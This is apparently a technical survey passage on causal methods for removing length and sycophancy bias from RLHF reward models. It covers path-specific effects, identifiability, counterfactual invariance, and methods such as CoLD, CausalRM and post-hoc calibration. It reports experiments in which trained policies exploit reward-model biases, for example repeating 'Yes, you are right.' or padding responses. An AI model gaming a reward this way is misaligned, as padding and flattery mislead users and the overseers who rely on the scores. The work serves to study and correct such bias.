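The right correction depends on why the judge adds 0.5 per sentence. If long answers merely look like more work, the 0.5 for the fourth point's sentence should not count, and 2 is the better figure. If a sentence of explanation makes a point clearer, the 0.5 should be credited to the fourth point. But the equation also adds 0.5 for a sentence of filler, which explains nothing, so one variable in the graph would cover both explanation and filler. In that case, the designer should split length into two variables before arguing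 about paths.

Dubois and colleagues tested a real version of this instruction by asking models either to "Answer with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as possible while keeping the necessary information. A GPT-4 judge compared the results with GPT-4 Turbo's standard output. GPT-4 Turbo's own win rate was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the verbose one. After a regression removed the effect of length differences, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The regression corresponds to fixing length, so it can't separate how much of the reduction in the gap came from padding and how much came from length that the extra content needed.

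### Wordiness that the instruction does not explain

Real responses vary in length for reasons other than the instruction. Suppose a writer who was asked to be brief makes 3 points in 9 sentences. The instruction added no padding, so the formula removes nothing. The response keeps its full score of 10.5, which is higher than the corrected score of the detailed response, even though the detailed response made more points in fewer sentences.

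In the admissions example, the correction rightly let the applicant keep the credit for her extra funding, but nobody has a similar claim to credit for unexplained wordiness. For a reward model, $A$ therefore has to stand for every choice that adds words without adding points, whatever prompted it. The correction then subtracts 0.5 for each sentence beyond the number the points required, and the 9-sentence response falls to 7.5, the same as the brief response with 3 points. This conclusion does not appear in any of the fairness papers, but it follows from the rule's different purpose here.

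This version doesn't require giving the reward model the instruction, which usually isn't among its inputs. It does require a count of the useful points in the response, and judging that is most of a reward model's job. Reasoning about paths may still help a designer who can count useful points, because the designer has to decide how much each point is worth, and the labels that would settle this also reflect length. The designer can also test part of the rule without counting anything, by adding filler to a response and checking that its score stays the same.

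### The nearest published rules

Several published papers contain parts of the rule, but none appears to state all of it for reward models. The full rule would treat the writer's choices as the cause, label each path, and compute the score with only the forbidden paths held at a reference value.

The closest graph is in *CoLD*, where Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) study process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. They want the score to depend on the path from step to correctness to score, and they call the path from step to length to score spurious. Their graph has no arrow between correctness and length, although they acknowledge that very short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning. Without that arrow, the graph cannot represent cases where making an extra point requires an extra sentence.

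To isolate the effect of correctness, Zheng and colleagues take the score at the actual correctness and length, then subtract the score at the same length with correctness removed. In the example above, with useful points in place of correctness, this gives a lead of 2, the same as fixing length. But the method works only because points and length contribute separately to the score. If the judge also added 0.1 times the number of useful points times the number of sentences, a response with 4 points would get a corrected score of 9.6 at 4 sentences and 10.4 at 6, so padding would again raise the score.

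*CoLD* also shows how the two systems can be mixed. The last node of its graph is the model's prediction, but Zheng and colleagues say that the training labels contain a bias toward verbosity. They therefore fit the biased labels first and subtract an estimate of the bias when the model is in use. They tested the corrected model by having it choose among 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct to problems from the MATH500 benchmark. Accuracy rose from 44.8% to 49.2%, and the chosen solutions were 44% shorter. Half of the candidates were deliberately lengthened versions of the other half, so some of that shortening came from choosing an original over its lengthened version.

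Shinoda and colleagues' method comes closest to the score for a pair. They fix the style neurons at the same values for both responses and subtract one response's score from the other's. This difference is a controlled direct effect, the effect that remains when a mediator is held at one chosen value in every case. The path they block lies entirely inside the reward model, and they don't separate padding from length that the content required.

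Fein and colleagues state a goal that fits the rule well. They want length to make no difference to the score when correctness stays the same, but they don't require scores to be unrelated to length overall. Both corrected scores in the worked example meet the equivalent condition, with useful points in place of correctness, so we can't use it to choose between them. Fein and colleagues' method is less selective than their goal. It finds the direction in the model's activations that separates verbose correct answers from concise ones, and removes that direction from every response.

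Other methods accept or reject each feature as a whole. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) requires counterfactual invariance, meaning that the score would be the same if the named feature had taken any other value. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) trains a model to divide its internal representation into a causal part, which predicts preferences, and a non-causal part, from which training removes information about the reward. Putting length in the non-causal part removes the credit for necessary length as well as for padding, while putting it in the causal part keeps both.

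Related rules exist outside reward modeling. *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) studies how to find the action with the best expected outcome when a mediator keeps the value it would have had under a baseline action. This is close to a permitted-path score for one response, but the paper leaves path-specific objectives in more general graphs to future work. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) connects path-specific fairness with objectives for agents that should pursue a goal through only some causal paths.

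Lamparth and colleagues most directly describe what is missing, which is a way to separate the routes by which a feature like length acts. They observe that existing corrections act on the whole feature. Most remove a statistical association, whereas a causal version would target the controlled direct effect. They leave separating the routes to future work because it would need interventions, trusted labels or assumptions about what stays constant across datasets.

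## When can the permitted part of the score be identified?

The permitted-path score depends on how long a response would have been if the writer had made the same points with less padding, which nobody observes. In the worked example we could calculate that length because we had invented the equations. A designer with real data has only the responses, some measurements of them and the raters' choices, which may not be enough.

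A quantity is identifiable if the available data and the assumed causal graph leave only one value that it could have. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) explain that a quantity is not identifiable if two causal models with the same graph would produce exactly the same data but give different values for it. A larger dataset would not help. They show that some path-specific effects are not identifiable even with the results of every experiment that anyone could run on the variables in the graph.

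### Cross-world independence

An ordinary experiment can identify a controlled direct effect by randomizing both the instruction and the length, then comparing scores at one chosen length. A natural direct effect is harder to identify because it involves $Y(1, L(0))$, the score under the detailed instruction with the length that the same response would have had under the brief one. Pearl notes that measuring such a quantity directly would require testing the same subjects twice, once under each condition. Statisticians call these quantities cross-world because they combine the results of two incompatible settings of one cause.

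Pearl proved that experiments can still recover the average under one further assumption. The length a response would have under the brief instruction must be statistically independent of the score it would get under the detailed instruction at any fixed length. (It is enough if this holds among responses to the same prompt.) The average is then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1, L(0))] = \sum_{l} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(A{=}1, L{=}l)]\; P(L{=}l \mid do(A{=}0))$$

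We average the scores of detailed responses at each length, then weight each average by how often that length occurs among brief responses.

The assumption, called cross-world independence, is easy to make without noticing. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) explains that it holds automatically in any structural causal model whose noise terms are independent. Chiappa and Gillam's linear example is one such model. But no experiment on the instruction and the length can test the assumption, because no single response shows both values that must be independent.

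The formula can also fail when experiments show no confounding. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) describes a hypothetical trial of the drug ivermectin for river blindness. Inside the trial, researchers assign the drug at random, and a clinic treats its side effects. Outside the trial, people choose whether to take the drug, and there is no clinic. People who readily accept medical care are more likely to take the drug outside the trial and more likely to use the clinic inside it. Their attitude therefore affects who takes the drug outside the trial and how well people see inside it, but it never does both in the same setting. An experiment that randomized both trial membership and the drug would find no confounding, and the formula would still give the wrong answer.

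Differences between writers could cause the same problem. Suppose half the writers are experts on the subject. When asked for detail, the experts make 6 points and the others make 4. When asked to be brief, everyone makes 3 points, but the experts spend one sentence on each and the others spend two. If everyone had made the points from their detailed answers but used as many sentences per point as in their brief ones, the experts would have written 6 sentences and the others 8, for an average of 7. A designer who assumes independence multiplies the average number of points, 5, by the average number of sentences per point, 1.5, and gets 7.5. Expertise never affects both the number of points and the sentences per point under the same instruction, so the designer couldn't detect the mistake from either set of responses.

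### The recanting witness

Independent noise is not enough to identify the effect along every path. Pearl gives an example whose graph has the same arrows as the one for instruction, points, length and score ($A$, $K$, $L$ and $Y$). He says the effect along $A \to K \to L \to Y$ can't be identified there. This effect corresponds to the credit for the length that the points required. He left open which path-specific effects are identifiable in general.

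Avin and colleagues worked out when a path-specific effect can be identified. The designer blocks some paths from cause to outcome and leaves the others open. The effect is unidentifiable if an open path leads from the cause to some variable, and both an open path and a blocked path continue from that variable to the outcome. Such a variable is called a recanting witness. If there isn't one, and no hidden variable affects two of the variables in the graph, the effect is identifiable.

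Their example concerns AZT, an early AIDS drug. AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Both treatments affect survival. Pneumonia also affects it directly, but headaches don't. Researchers can identify the effect of AZT with the painkiller path blocked but not with the antibiotic path blocked. Blocking the antibiotic path would require pneumonia to take the value it would have with AZT when it affects survival directly, and the value it would have without AZT when it leads to antibiotics. Steen and Vansteelandt compare such a variable to a witness who gives one statement and then has to retract it.

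In the reward-model graph, a designer who forbids only padding blocks $A \to L \to Y$. The arrow from $A$ to $K$ then carries only the detailed instruction, so $K$ takes a single value and there is no recanting witness. If the noise terms are independent, the average permitted-path score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y(K(1), L(0, K(1)))\big] = \sum_{k,l} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid k, l]\; P(l \mid A{=}0, k)\; P(k \mid A{=}1)$$

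Every term on the right describes responses that exist. We need to know how many points detailed responses make, how long brief responses are when they make that many points, and how judges score responses with a given number of points and length.

A stricter designer might also block $A \to K \to L \to Y$ and keep only $A \to K \to Y$. The score then becomes $Y(K(1), L(0, K(0)))$. This makes $K$ a recanting witness, because the score depends on both the points this writer made and the points the same writer would have made under the other instruction.

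Suppose that when asked to be brief, half of the writers make 2 points and half make 4, and when asked for detail, half make 4 and half make 6. Each point takes one sentence, and the detailed instruction adds two sentences of padding. The judge gives 2 for each point, 0.5 for each sentence, and 0.1 times the number of points times the number of sentences. If each writer answers only once, we can't tell from the data how many more points each would make when asked for detail. Every writer might make 2 more, or those who would have made 2 might make 6 while those who would have made 4 still make 4.

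| Average score | Every writer gains 2 points | Half gain 4 points, half gain none |
|---|---|---|
| Brief responses | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Detailed responses | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Detailed, padding blocked | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Detailed, only $A \to K \to Y$ kept | 13.1 | 12.9 |

The two columns differ in the last row, but no experiment on the instruction, points and length would distinguish them. The rule against padding alone therefore requires less information from the data than the rule against all influence of length.

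Stronger assumptions can remove the disagreement. If the judge's score had no term that multiplies points by length, both columns would give 11.5 in the last row, because only the averages of $K(1)$ and $K(0)$ would matter. We could instead keep the term but assume that every writer gains the same number of points, which rules out the right-hand column. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) prove general versions of both results in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*. The earlier worked example satisfied both conditions, so its total effect of 3.5 could be divided among the three paths.

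Hidden common causes can make even the padding rule unidentifiable. For example, a writer who knows the subject well may make more points and also explain each one at greater length. Steen and Vansteelandt describe a broader criterion, due to Ilya Shpitser, that groups variables linked by hidden causes into "districts". Expertise puts points and length in one district, and the padding rule requires that district to respond to two different instructions. Proximal methods try to get around this by using measured stand-ins for the hidden causes. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) develops four such strategies for the same kind of quantity as the permitted-path score. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) is about the case where the witness itself is hidden. Useful points are normally hidden in this way because preference datasets don't count them.

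These conditions are easy to neglect in practice. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) examined path-specific fairness experiments from two of the best-known papers in the field. The experiments used Adult, a widely used income dataset, and the 2022 paper concluded that the conditions that guarantee identifiability did not hold there.

### What the weaker substitutes cost

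A designer who can't defend cross-world assumptions can estimate a different quantity. Nabi and Benkeser (2026) review the main alternatives in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*.

Controlled effects are the most familiar. Robins and colleagues note that researchers can test the assumptions behind them by randomizing both the cause and the mediator, then comparing the results with those from randomizing the cause alone. But the size of a controlled effect can depend on the value at which the mediator is held. In the last example, an extra point is worth 2.2 when length is held at two sentences and 3 at ten. A controlled effect also removes the credit for length that the content needed, as we saw earlier. Indirect effects have no controlled version because, as Pearl notes, holding variables constant can't block the direct path from cause to outcome.

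An interventional effect replaces the value a mediator would have had in a particular case with a random draw from the values it has across many cases. If we give each detailed response a length drawn at random from the brief responses, the last row of the table becomes 13.0 in both columns, and we can calculate this without knowing how much each writer gained.

Nabi and Benkeser object that this no longer measures how much of an effect passes through the mediator, and that hardly anyone would carry out such an intervention. Doctors, for example, don't assign patients random values of a mediator. The second objection is weak for reward models, because a designer can score a response with $k$ points as if its length were typical of brief responses with $k$ points, by averaging over those lengths. The designer chooses the scoring rule, so it doesn't have to recover what one writer would have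 done. The average also removes unexplained wordiness, which a reward model shouldn't credit.

The first objection matters if the designer wants to say which path causes a bias. Le and colleagues compared natural path-specific effects with a type of interventional effect that replaces the recanting witness with random draws. Across 320 simulated settings with nonlinear models, grouped into four scenarios, the two disagreed about the sign of an effect in 5% to 43% of cases and about which path was larger in 15% to 56%. The disagreement depended heavily on how the witness's values under the two treatments were correlated, which the data can't show.

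Separable effects divide the cause into components. Robins and colleagues explain them with nicotine-free cigarettes. Suppose nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, while the other toxins in cigarettes don't affect blood pressure. Then the heart attack risk a smoker would have with a nonsmoker's blood pressure is the same as the risk of someone who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes. An experiment could therefore measure this cross-world quantity once the cigarettes exist.

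An instruction to a writer is easier to split into parts than a cigarette is. One part could set how many points to make, and another how much to pad them. A writer told to cover everything a detailed answer would, with no more padding than a brief answer, would produce the response that the permitted-path score describes. In the example with the experts, this experiment would give the correct average of 7 sentences. However, each part must affect only what it is supposed to affect, and a request for no padding might also lead writers to drop points.

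Splitting the instruction doesn't help with the stricter rule, because the paths $A \to K \to Y$ and $A \to K \to L \to Y$ begin with the same arrow. Any component that changes the number of points affects the score along both paths.

The last option is to calculate bounds, the range of values that the data allow, instead of a single number. Suppose 30% of brief responses are long, and raters approve of half of all brief responses. Among detailed responses, they approve of 60% of the short ones and 80% of the long ones. Suppose also that there is no ordinary confounding. If we assume cross-world independence, the natural direct effect of the detailed instruction on approval is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.5, or 16 percentage points. Without that assumption, the formula that Robins and colleagues give for two-valued variables allows anything from −10 to +40 points, so we wouldn't know whether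 the effect was positive. Nabi and Benkeser note that bounds are often wide, but a justified assumption about the direction of an effect can narrow them.

### What preference comparisons leave open

So far we have assumed that the designer observes the score $Y$, but preference data contain only choices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat the prompt and the two responses as a treatment and the rater's choice as its outcome in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They show that, under standard conditions, the data identify the difference between the two responses' rewards. The data don't identify the rewards themselves, because adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes no predicted choice. This constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

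The permitted-path score is used to compare two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the scores of all responses to that prompt does no harm. But it does affect measurements that pool prompts. If we add 5 to the score of every response to a coding prompt, the reward model fits the data exactly as well as before, but if coding answers tend to be long, the correlation between length and score rises. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of a score's reliance on a feature changes under such shifts, and they provide a version that doesn't.

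The shift is a bigger problem for agreement with the user, because the user's opinion is part of the prompt. A designer may want to know how a response's score would have changed if the user had held the opposite view. No rater compared the same response under two prompts, so the data don't determine the answer. The data can show whether an agreeing response's lead over a correcting one grows or shrinks when the user's view changes. A counterfactual rule about sycophancy should therefore apply to that lead rather than to a single response's score.

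### Raters who differ

The standard conditions include unconfoundedness, meaning that nothing unobserved affects both which texts a rater sees and what the rater prefers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that this condition easily fails when people rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves. For example, medical experts ask more specialized questions, receive answers full of jargon, and are also more likely to prefer such answers. A reward model trained on their choices may learn that technical detail is good in general, when it is good only for the experts. Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove this confounding, although the raters would still disagree.

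Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the problem on a public dataset with one set of prompts about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. They simulated raters who each cared about one of the two goals, and varied how often a rater's goal matched the type of prompt. When the two always matched in the training data, all three reward models did well on new matched examples but were right slightly less than 55% of the time on mismatched ones. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatched examples. The models were given each rater's goal, which real preference datasets rarely record.

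### A text determines its own length

Positivity is the condition that every combination of values being compared can occur. It can't hold for whole texts, since a dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. It also fails in a more basic way for the comparison a designer would most like to make, which is how raters would judge the same text at a different length. No data can show this, because a text's words determine its length.

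Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that the reward depends on a limited number of underlying features, and require positivity only for combinations of those features. We then compare different texts that make the same points at different lengths. Some combinations are still rare. For example, few complete answers are succinct, because they usually need some elaboration.

The earlier table has a gap of this kind. No brief response in that example made 6 points, so we couldn't have learned from ordinary data how long one would be. We filled in the length using the invented rule of one sentence per point. In practice, the formula for the permitted-path score needs brief responses that cover as much as the detailed ones, and if there were none, a regression would extrapolate without warning. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) says that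 researchers have paid much less attention to positivity for mediated effects than for total effects.

Positivity can also hold in principle but be too weak to help. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets in which truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated to different degrees, and defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following. They then tested the reward models on new examples where the correlation was negative. Accuracy was 64.5% after training with no correlation, 59.7% with a correlation of 0.6 and 57.8% with 0.9. The correlation in the full dataset they started from is 0.63. They correctly describe this as a statistical problem rather than a failure of identifiability, since unlimited data would eventually separate the two features, but the problem remains for anyone with a finite dataset.

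### When the features are hidden too

Most datasets don't include a count of useful points, so some researchers try to learn the relevant features from the text. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that this is possible in two situations.

In one case, the designer can measure a surrogate for the unwanted feature, such as response length. If the hidden features that depend on the surrogate vary enough with it, a model can recover all the information in the features that are independent of it. This is an identifiability result, but its target differs from the permitted part of the score. Useful points are correlated with length, so they count as spurious under the theorem when length is the surrogate. The recovered features would leave out much of the information that the permitted path is supposed to carry.

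In the other situation there is no surrogate, but several raters judge the responses, each relying on a different set of features. Under further conditions, including that each rater's reward is a linear function of the features, the model can recover the features that all the raters share. These are the right features only if every rater uses all the legitimate ones and no illegitimate feature is common to all raters. Ng and colleagues say that a spurious factor shared by all raters would be indistinguishable from a true one. If every rater favors longer responses, for example, their method will treat length as a legitimate feature.

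The text experiments cover only the case with a surrogate. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to training responses so that it usually accompanied the correct answer, then weakened that link in the test data. Their reward model's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary one. An added phrase is an easy case because it carries no content a reader might want.

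### Paths inside the reward model

Most of these difficulties disappear if we ask only about the reward model's own computation. According to Robins and colleagues, a cross-world quantity can be observed only in an experiment that gives the same subject both treatments without the first affecting the second. This is rarely possible with patients, but a trained reward model with fixed weights is an ideal subject because it always gives the same output for the same input and keeps no memory of earlier runs.

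A researcher can run the model on a brief response, record the activations of some neurons, then run it on a detailed response with the recorded values inserted. The resulting score is a nested counterfactual, computed exactly and without assuming independent noise. This works even when there is a recanting witness, because the researcher can send a neuron's value from one run to one part of the network and its value from the other run to another part.

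The calculation doesn't show what the neurons represent, though. Suppose a neuron's activation rises with the number of sentences, and researchers label it a length neuron. Resetting it to its value for a brief response has the same drawback as fixing length. The effect of the reset can be calculated exactly, but calling it the effect of padding is a claim about how responses get written, which needs the same evidence as before.

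The network also can't contain the distinction that the padding rule depends on, because the paths $A \to L$ and $A \to K \to L$ both end before the reward model receives its input. That input is a finished text, in which a sentence of filler and a sentence that makes a point each add one to the length. The model may have learned to tell the two kinds of sentence apart, but a researcher can find out only by testing it on texts in which someone has already separated them.

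## What is gained by making the score independent of a feature?

Preference datasets rarely contain texts in which someone has separated padding from content, but most published corrections don't need such texts. The designer picks a feature, such as length, and uses existing comparisons to adjust the reward model until its score no longer depends on that feature, so no one has to rewrite any responses.

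Saying that a score "no longer depends" on length can mean that changing a response's length would leave its score the same, which is a causal property. It can also mean that long and short responses in a dataset receive similar scores, which is only a statistical property. A score can have either property without the other.

### Blocking every path from the feature

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave the causal property a definition that later work on reward models adopted. They call a predictor $f$ counterfactually invariant to a feature $Z$ if

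$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$, where $X(z)$ is the text that would have existed if the feature had been $z$ and nothing else had changed. This is counterfactual fairness with a feature of the text in place of race or sex, and it makes no exception for any path.

Suppose a model predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get, and its designer wants it to ignore the reviewer's sentiment. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. The detail is useful, but an invariant predictor can't use it because sentiment caused it. According to Veitch and colleagues, such a predictor can use only the part of the text that the feature doesn't influence.

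A score that is invariant to length can't reward coverage if length causes coverage. If the writer chooses the points first, so that coverage affects length instead, the score can reward coverage, provided it ignores length itself.

The designer gains stability when the non-causal association between the feature and the label changes. Suppose only this association changes in new data, while the causal relationships and the overall distribution of labels stay the same. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, the best invariant predictor on the old data is also the best invariant predictor on the new data. They tested this on Amazon reviews by reversing the association between sentiment and the label. Ordinary classifiers lost accuracy quickly, in one case falling below chance. Classifiers trained toward invariance held up better but were somewhat less accurate on data like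 their training data. This stability would be valuable in a reward model because a policy in training soon writes responses unlike those the raters compared.

Making the score independent of a feature can exclude useful information, such as the detail in the enthusiastic review. Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant predictor leaves such information out even when it would help in every dataset. They also show that invariance is the best protection against the worst case, but they show this only for associations they call purely spurious, where that information adds nothing. Length fails this condition whenever a longer answer has room for more useful points.

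### Why the statistical test depends on the graph

Nobody observes the same response at two lengths, so a designer can't check invariance directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive a statistical pattern that every invariant predictor must show. The pattern depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

Readers vote on a review after reading it, so the text causes the label. If a hidden common cause links the feature to the label, an invariant prediction must be independent of the feature, written $f(X) \perp Z$. A film reviewer chooses a star rating before writing, so the label causes the text. In that case, the prediction must be independent of the feature among texts with the same label, written $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$.

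Suppose fans of romantic comedies rate films generously. A predictor that uses only the amount of praise in a review will correctly predict higher ratings for romantic comedies. But among five-star reviews, genre no longer helps predict the amount of praise. This conditional independence also holds when the text causes the label but the association between feature and label comes from how the data was selected, as long as that association is purely spurious.

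In fairness research, these two conditions are called demographic parity and equalized odds, and a predictor generally can't satisfy both. Enforcing the wrong one can do harm. In one experiment where the label caused the text, Veitch and colleagues penalized violations of unconditional independence, and the classifier became more sensitive to swapped adjectives. In another, they attached a meaningless marker to common words. With the conditional penalty, which matched the causal graph, only 1.4% of predictions flipped when the marker changed. With the unconditional penalty, at least 2.8% flipped, and accuracy fell greatly.

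Even the right pattern is necessary but not sufficient. It describes a distribution, whereas invariance applies to each text, and a variable missing from the graph can hide an effect. The earlier worked example shows how a score can pass the test and still respond to length. A brief response makes 3 points in 3 sentences, and a detailed one makes 4 points in 6 sentences. With $K$ for points and $L$ for sentences, here are four possible scores:

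| Score | Brief response | Detailed response | Effect of a filler sentence | Effect of a new point made in one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: $2K + 0.5L$ | 7.5 | 11 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Decorrelated: $2K - 0.67L$ | 4 | 4 | −0.67 | +1.33 |
| Length ignored: $2K$ | 6 | 8 | 0 | +2 |
| Padding blocked: $2.5K$ | 7.5 | 10 | 0 | +2.5 |

Only the decorrelated score is independent of length in these data. It achieves this by subtracting two thirds of a point for every sentence, so filler still changes the score. The last two scores don't respond to filler, but they are correlated with length because detailed responses make more points. A penalty on dependence would penalize both scores for that correlation and push them toward the decorrelated score.

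Veitch and colleagues assume that the part of the text the feature doesn't influence is also statistically independent of the feature. They acknowledge that a common cause can break this assumption, and that their method then discards more information than necessary. We should expect this to be the normal case when the feature is length, because an instruction to write in detail adds both points and sentences.

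### Penalizing dependence during training

*Beyond Reward Hacking* brings the unconditional test to reward models. Its graph includes an arrow from the unwanted feature straight to the rater's label, since raters may be biased. The researchers sort responses into bins by the feature and add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are by comparing their whole shapes as well as their averages. It is zero when the distributions match. A conditional version computes the penalty separately for chosen and rejected responses.

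In the sycophancy experiment, each prompt gave a question and the user's tentative answer. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response with 80% probability and to the rejected one with 20% probability. They trained policies against the resulting reward models and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the conditional one to 19.78%.

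Veitch and colleagues' theorem may explain why the conditional version did better. The researchers placed the phrase according to the label, so the label caused the feature. Consider an ideal score that ignores the phrase and gives 1 to every chosen response and 0 to every rejected one. Of the responses with the phrase, 80% are chosen, so they average 0.8, while those without it average 0.2. The unconditional penalty applies to that gap, but the conditional penalty is zero because chosen responses all score 1 and rejected responses all score 0, with or without the phrase. In ordinary preference data, raters read the text before they choose, so the conditional version may lose this advantage.

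We also learn little about flattery from this experiment, because the user's tentative answer was correct in every prompt and "Yes, you are right." was therefore true. The penalty made the policy less likely to use a stock phrase, which is much easier than teaching it to disagree with a user who is wrong.

For length, the researchers trained 60 policies with penalized reward models and 56 with ordinary ones, most of which had a fixed deduction for length. The penalized models generally led to higher win rates against the starting model. With stronger penalties, they also ranked shorter responses higher among 50 candidates, but a score that had stopped rewarding content as well as padding could produce the same ranking.

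In the third experiment, the researchers filtered reviews so that every positive one involved a particular concept, such as food. With price as the concept in Yelp reviews, a measure of reliance on the concept fell from 18.88 to 6.86 with the unconditional penalty and to 0.52 with the conditional one. Accuracy rose from between 59% and 72% to at least 94% with both penalties. On IMDB film reviews where the concept was present, accuracy averaged 73.9% with the ordinary reward model, 88.0% with the unconditional penalty and only 57.6% with the conditional one. The conditional version still had the lowest measured bias, but a classifier that guessed between "positive" and "negative" would also have low bias because it wouldn't rely on any concept.

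The fourth experiment grouped conversations into 60 bins by age, gender and race. The average influence of these attributes on yes-or-no decisions fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and to 0.058 with the unconditional one. When a person's gender could be inferred only from their name, the conditional penalty raised gender's influence from 0.181 to 0.264. Neither version was consistently better across the four experiments, so a designer can't simply adopt one as a default.

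### Splitting the representation

A binned penalty works only on features that the designer has named. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* proposes CausalRM, a method that doesn't require naming them. It converts the reward model's final internal state into 128 numbers meant to be causal and 512 meant to be non-causal, and computes the score from the 128 alone. A small adversarial network is trained to predict the rater's choice from the non-causal numbers, while the representation is trained to make those predictions fail. Another network reconstructs the original state from both parts, which discourages the loss of information. A compression penalty limits how much information each part can hold.

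In the paper's graph, the causal and non-causal parts both have an arrow to the score, and CausalRM cuts the arrow from the non-causal part. This stops padding from affecting the score only if the information about padding is in the non-causal part. The adversarial step doesn't ensure that, because if length helps predict raters' choices, the step pushes information about length out of the non-causal part, just as it does with information about accuracy.

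The paper proves that the causal part is recoverable if the data come from several environments in which the spurious features vary and the learned representation has the same distribution in all of them. But the training procedure uses a single preference dataset and never compares environments.

The results are better than this argument would lead us to expect. In one test, the researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. On test data where the phrase was uninformative, an ordinary reward model was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than one trained on clean data. CausalRM lost only 1.7 points and reached 70.6%, compared with 67.1% for an MMD penalty that targeted the phrase. Removing the adversary lowered CausalRM's accuracy by 3.3 points, while removing both compression penalties lowered it by 24.6, so compression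 may account for much of the improvement.

The researchers also grouped preferred solutions to math problems by length and measured the standard deviation of the groups' average scores. It was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.09 for an MMD penalty on length. This is still a correlation, so we can't infer from it how padding a particular solution would change its score.

In another test, a real intervention, they changed only the final answer in a solution and left the reasoning alone. Replacing a correct answer with a wrong one lowered CausalRM's score in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for an ordinary reward model. The reverse edit raised the score in 86.6% of cases, compared with 63.7%. CausalRM therefore responds more reliably to the correctness of the answer, a path that any designer would permit. The edits added no padding, so they don't show whether CausalRM blocks the forbidden path from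 padding to the score.

### Subtracting length's contribution

A designer can also leave the reward model alone and correct its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a score is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(c(x))$$

where $c(x)$ is the number of characters in the response. They estimate the bias by local regression. At each length, this fits a line to the scores of responses of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight. The fitted value is the estimated bias, and they subtract it from the score. The correction requires no retraining and takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 responses on one processor.

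Huang and colleagues have to assume that two responses have the same expected true quality, whatever their lengths. This rules out a causal graph in which length leads to coverage or useful points lead to length. In the worked example, the fitted value rises by 3.5 between 3 and 6 sentences. Subtracting the fitted value gives the decorrelated score in the table, and this removes the credit for the fourth point along with the credit for padding. Removing the correlation can thus create a new causal effect, a penalty for every sentence.

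Huang and colleagues recognize that their assumption can fail and offer a constant that scales the correction down. In the example, subtracting three sevenths of the fitted value would remove the half point per sentence that comes from length itself, leaving the score $2K$. But a designer can't find that fraction from scores and lengths alone.

The correction still performs well on benchmarks. Across 33 reward models, it raised accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of human-preference tests, by an average of 3.11 points, and the largest drop was about one point. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. The researchers also used corrected FsfairX scores to choose training pairs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Its win rate was 51.4%, compared with 41.8% when they used the original scores, and its average response shrank from 2,404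 characters to 1,867. That win rate is adjusted for length, so it may not fully reflect the content that shorter answers leave out. Even so, the RewardBench gains suggest that, for many of these models, removing length bias improved accuracy more than losing credit for content reduced it.

Fein and colleagues estimate what to remove from a more careful comparison. They take correct answers to the same math questions in verbose and concise versions, and average the reward model's final internal state over each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction $p$, which they call a probe. For a new response with internal state $h$, they remove the component along that direction:

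$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength and is normally 1. If the last layer is linear with weights $w$, this subtracts $\alpha(w^\top p)(p^\top h)$ from the score. Huang and colleagues' method also subtracts a contribution, but here the contribution comes from answers that are all correct, so it is closer to a causal effect of wordiness on the model's score.

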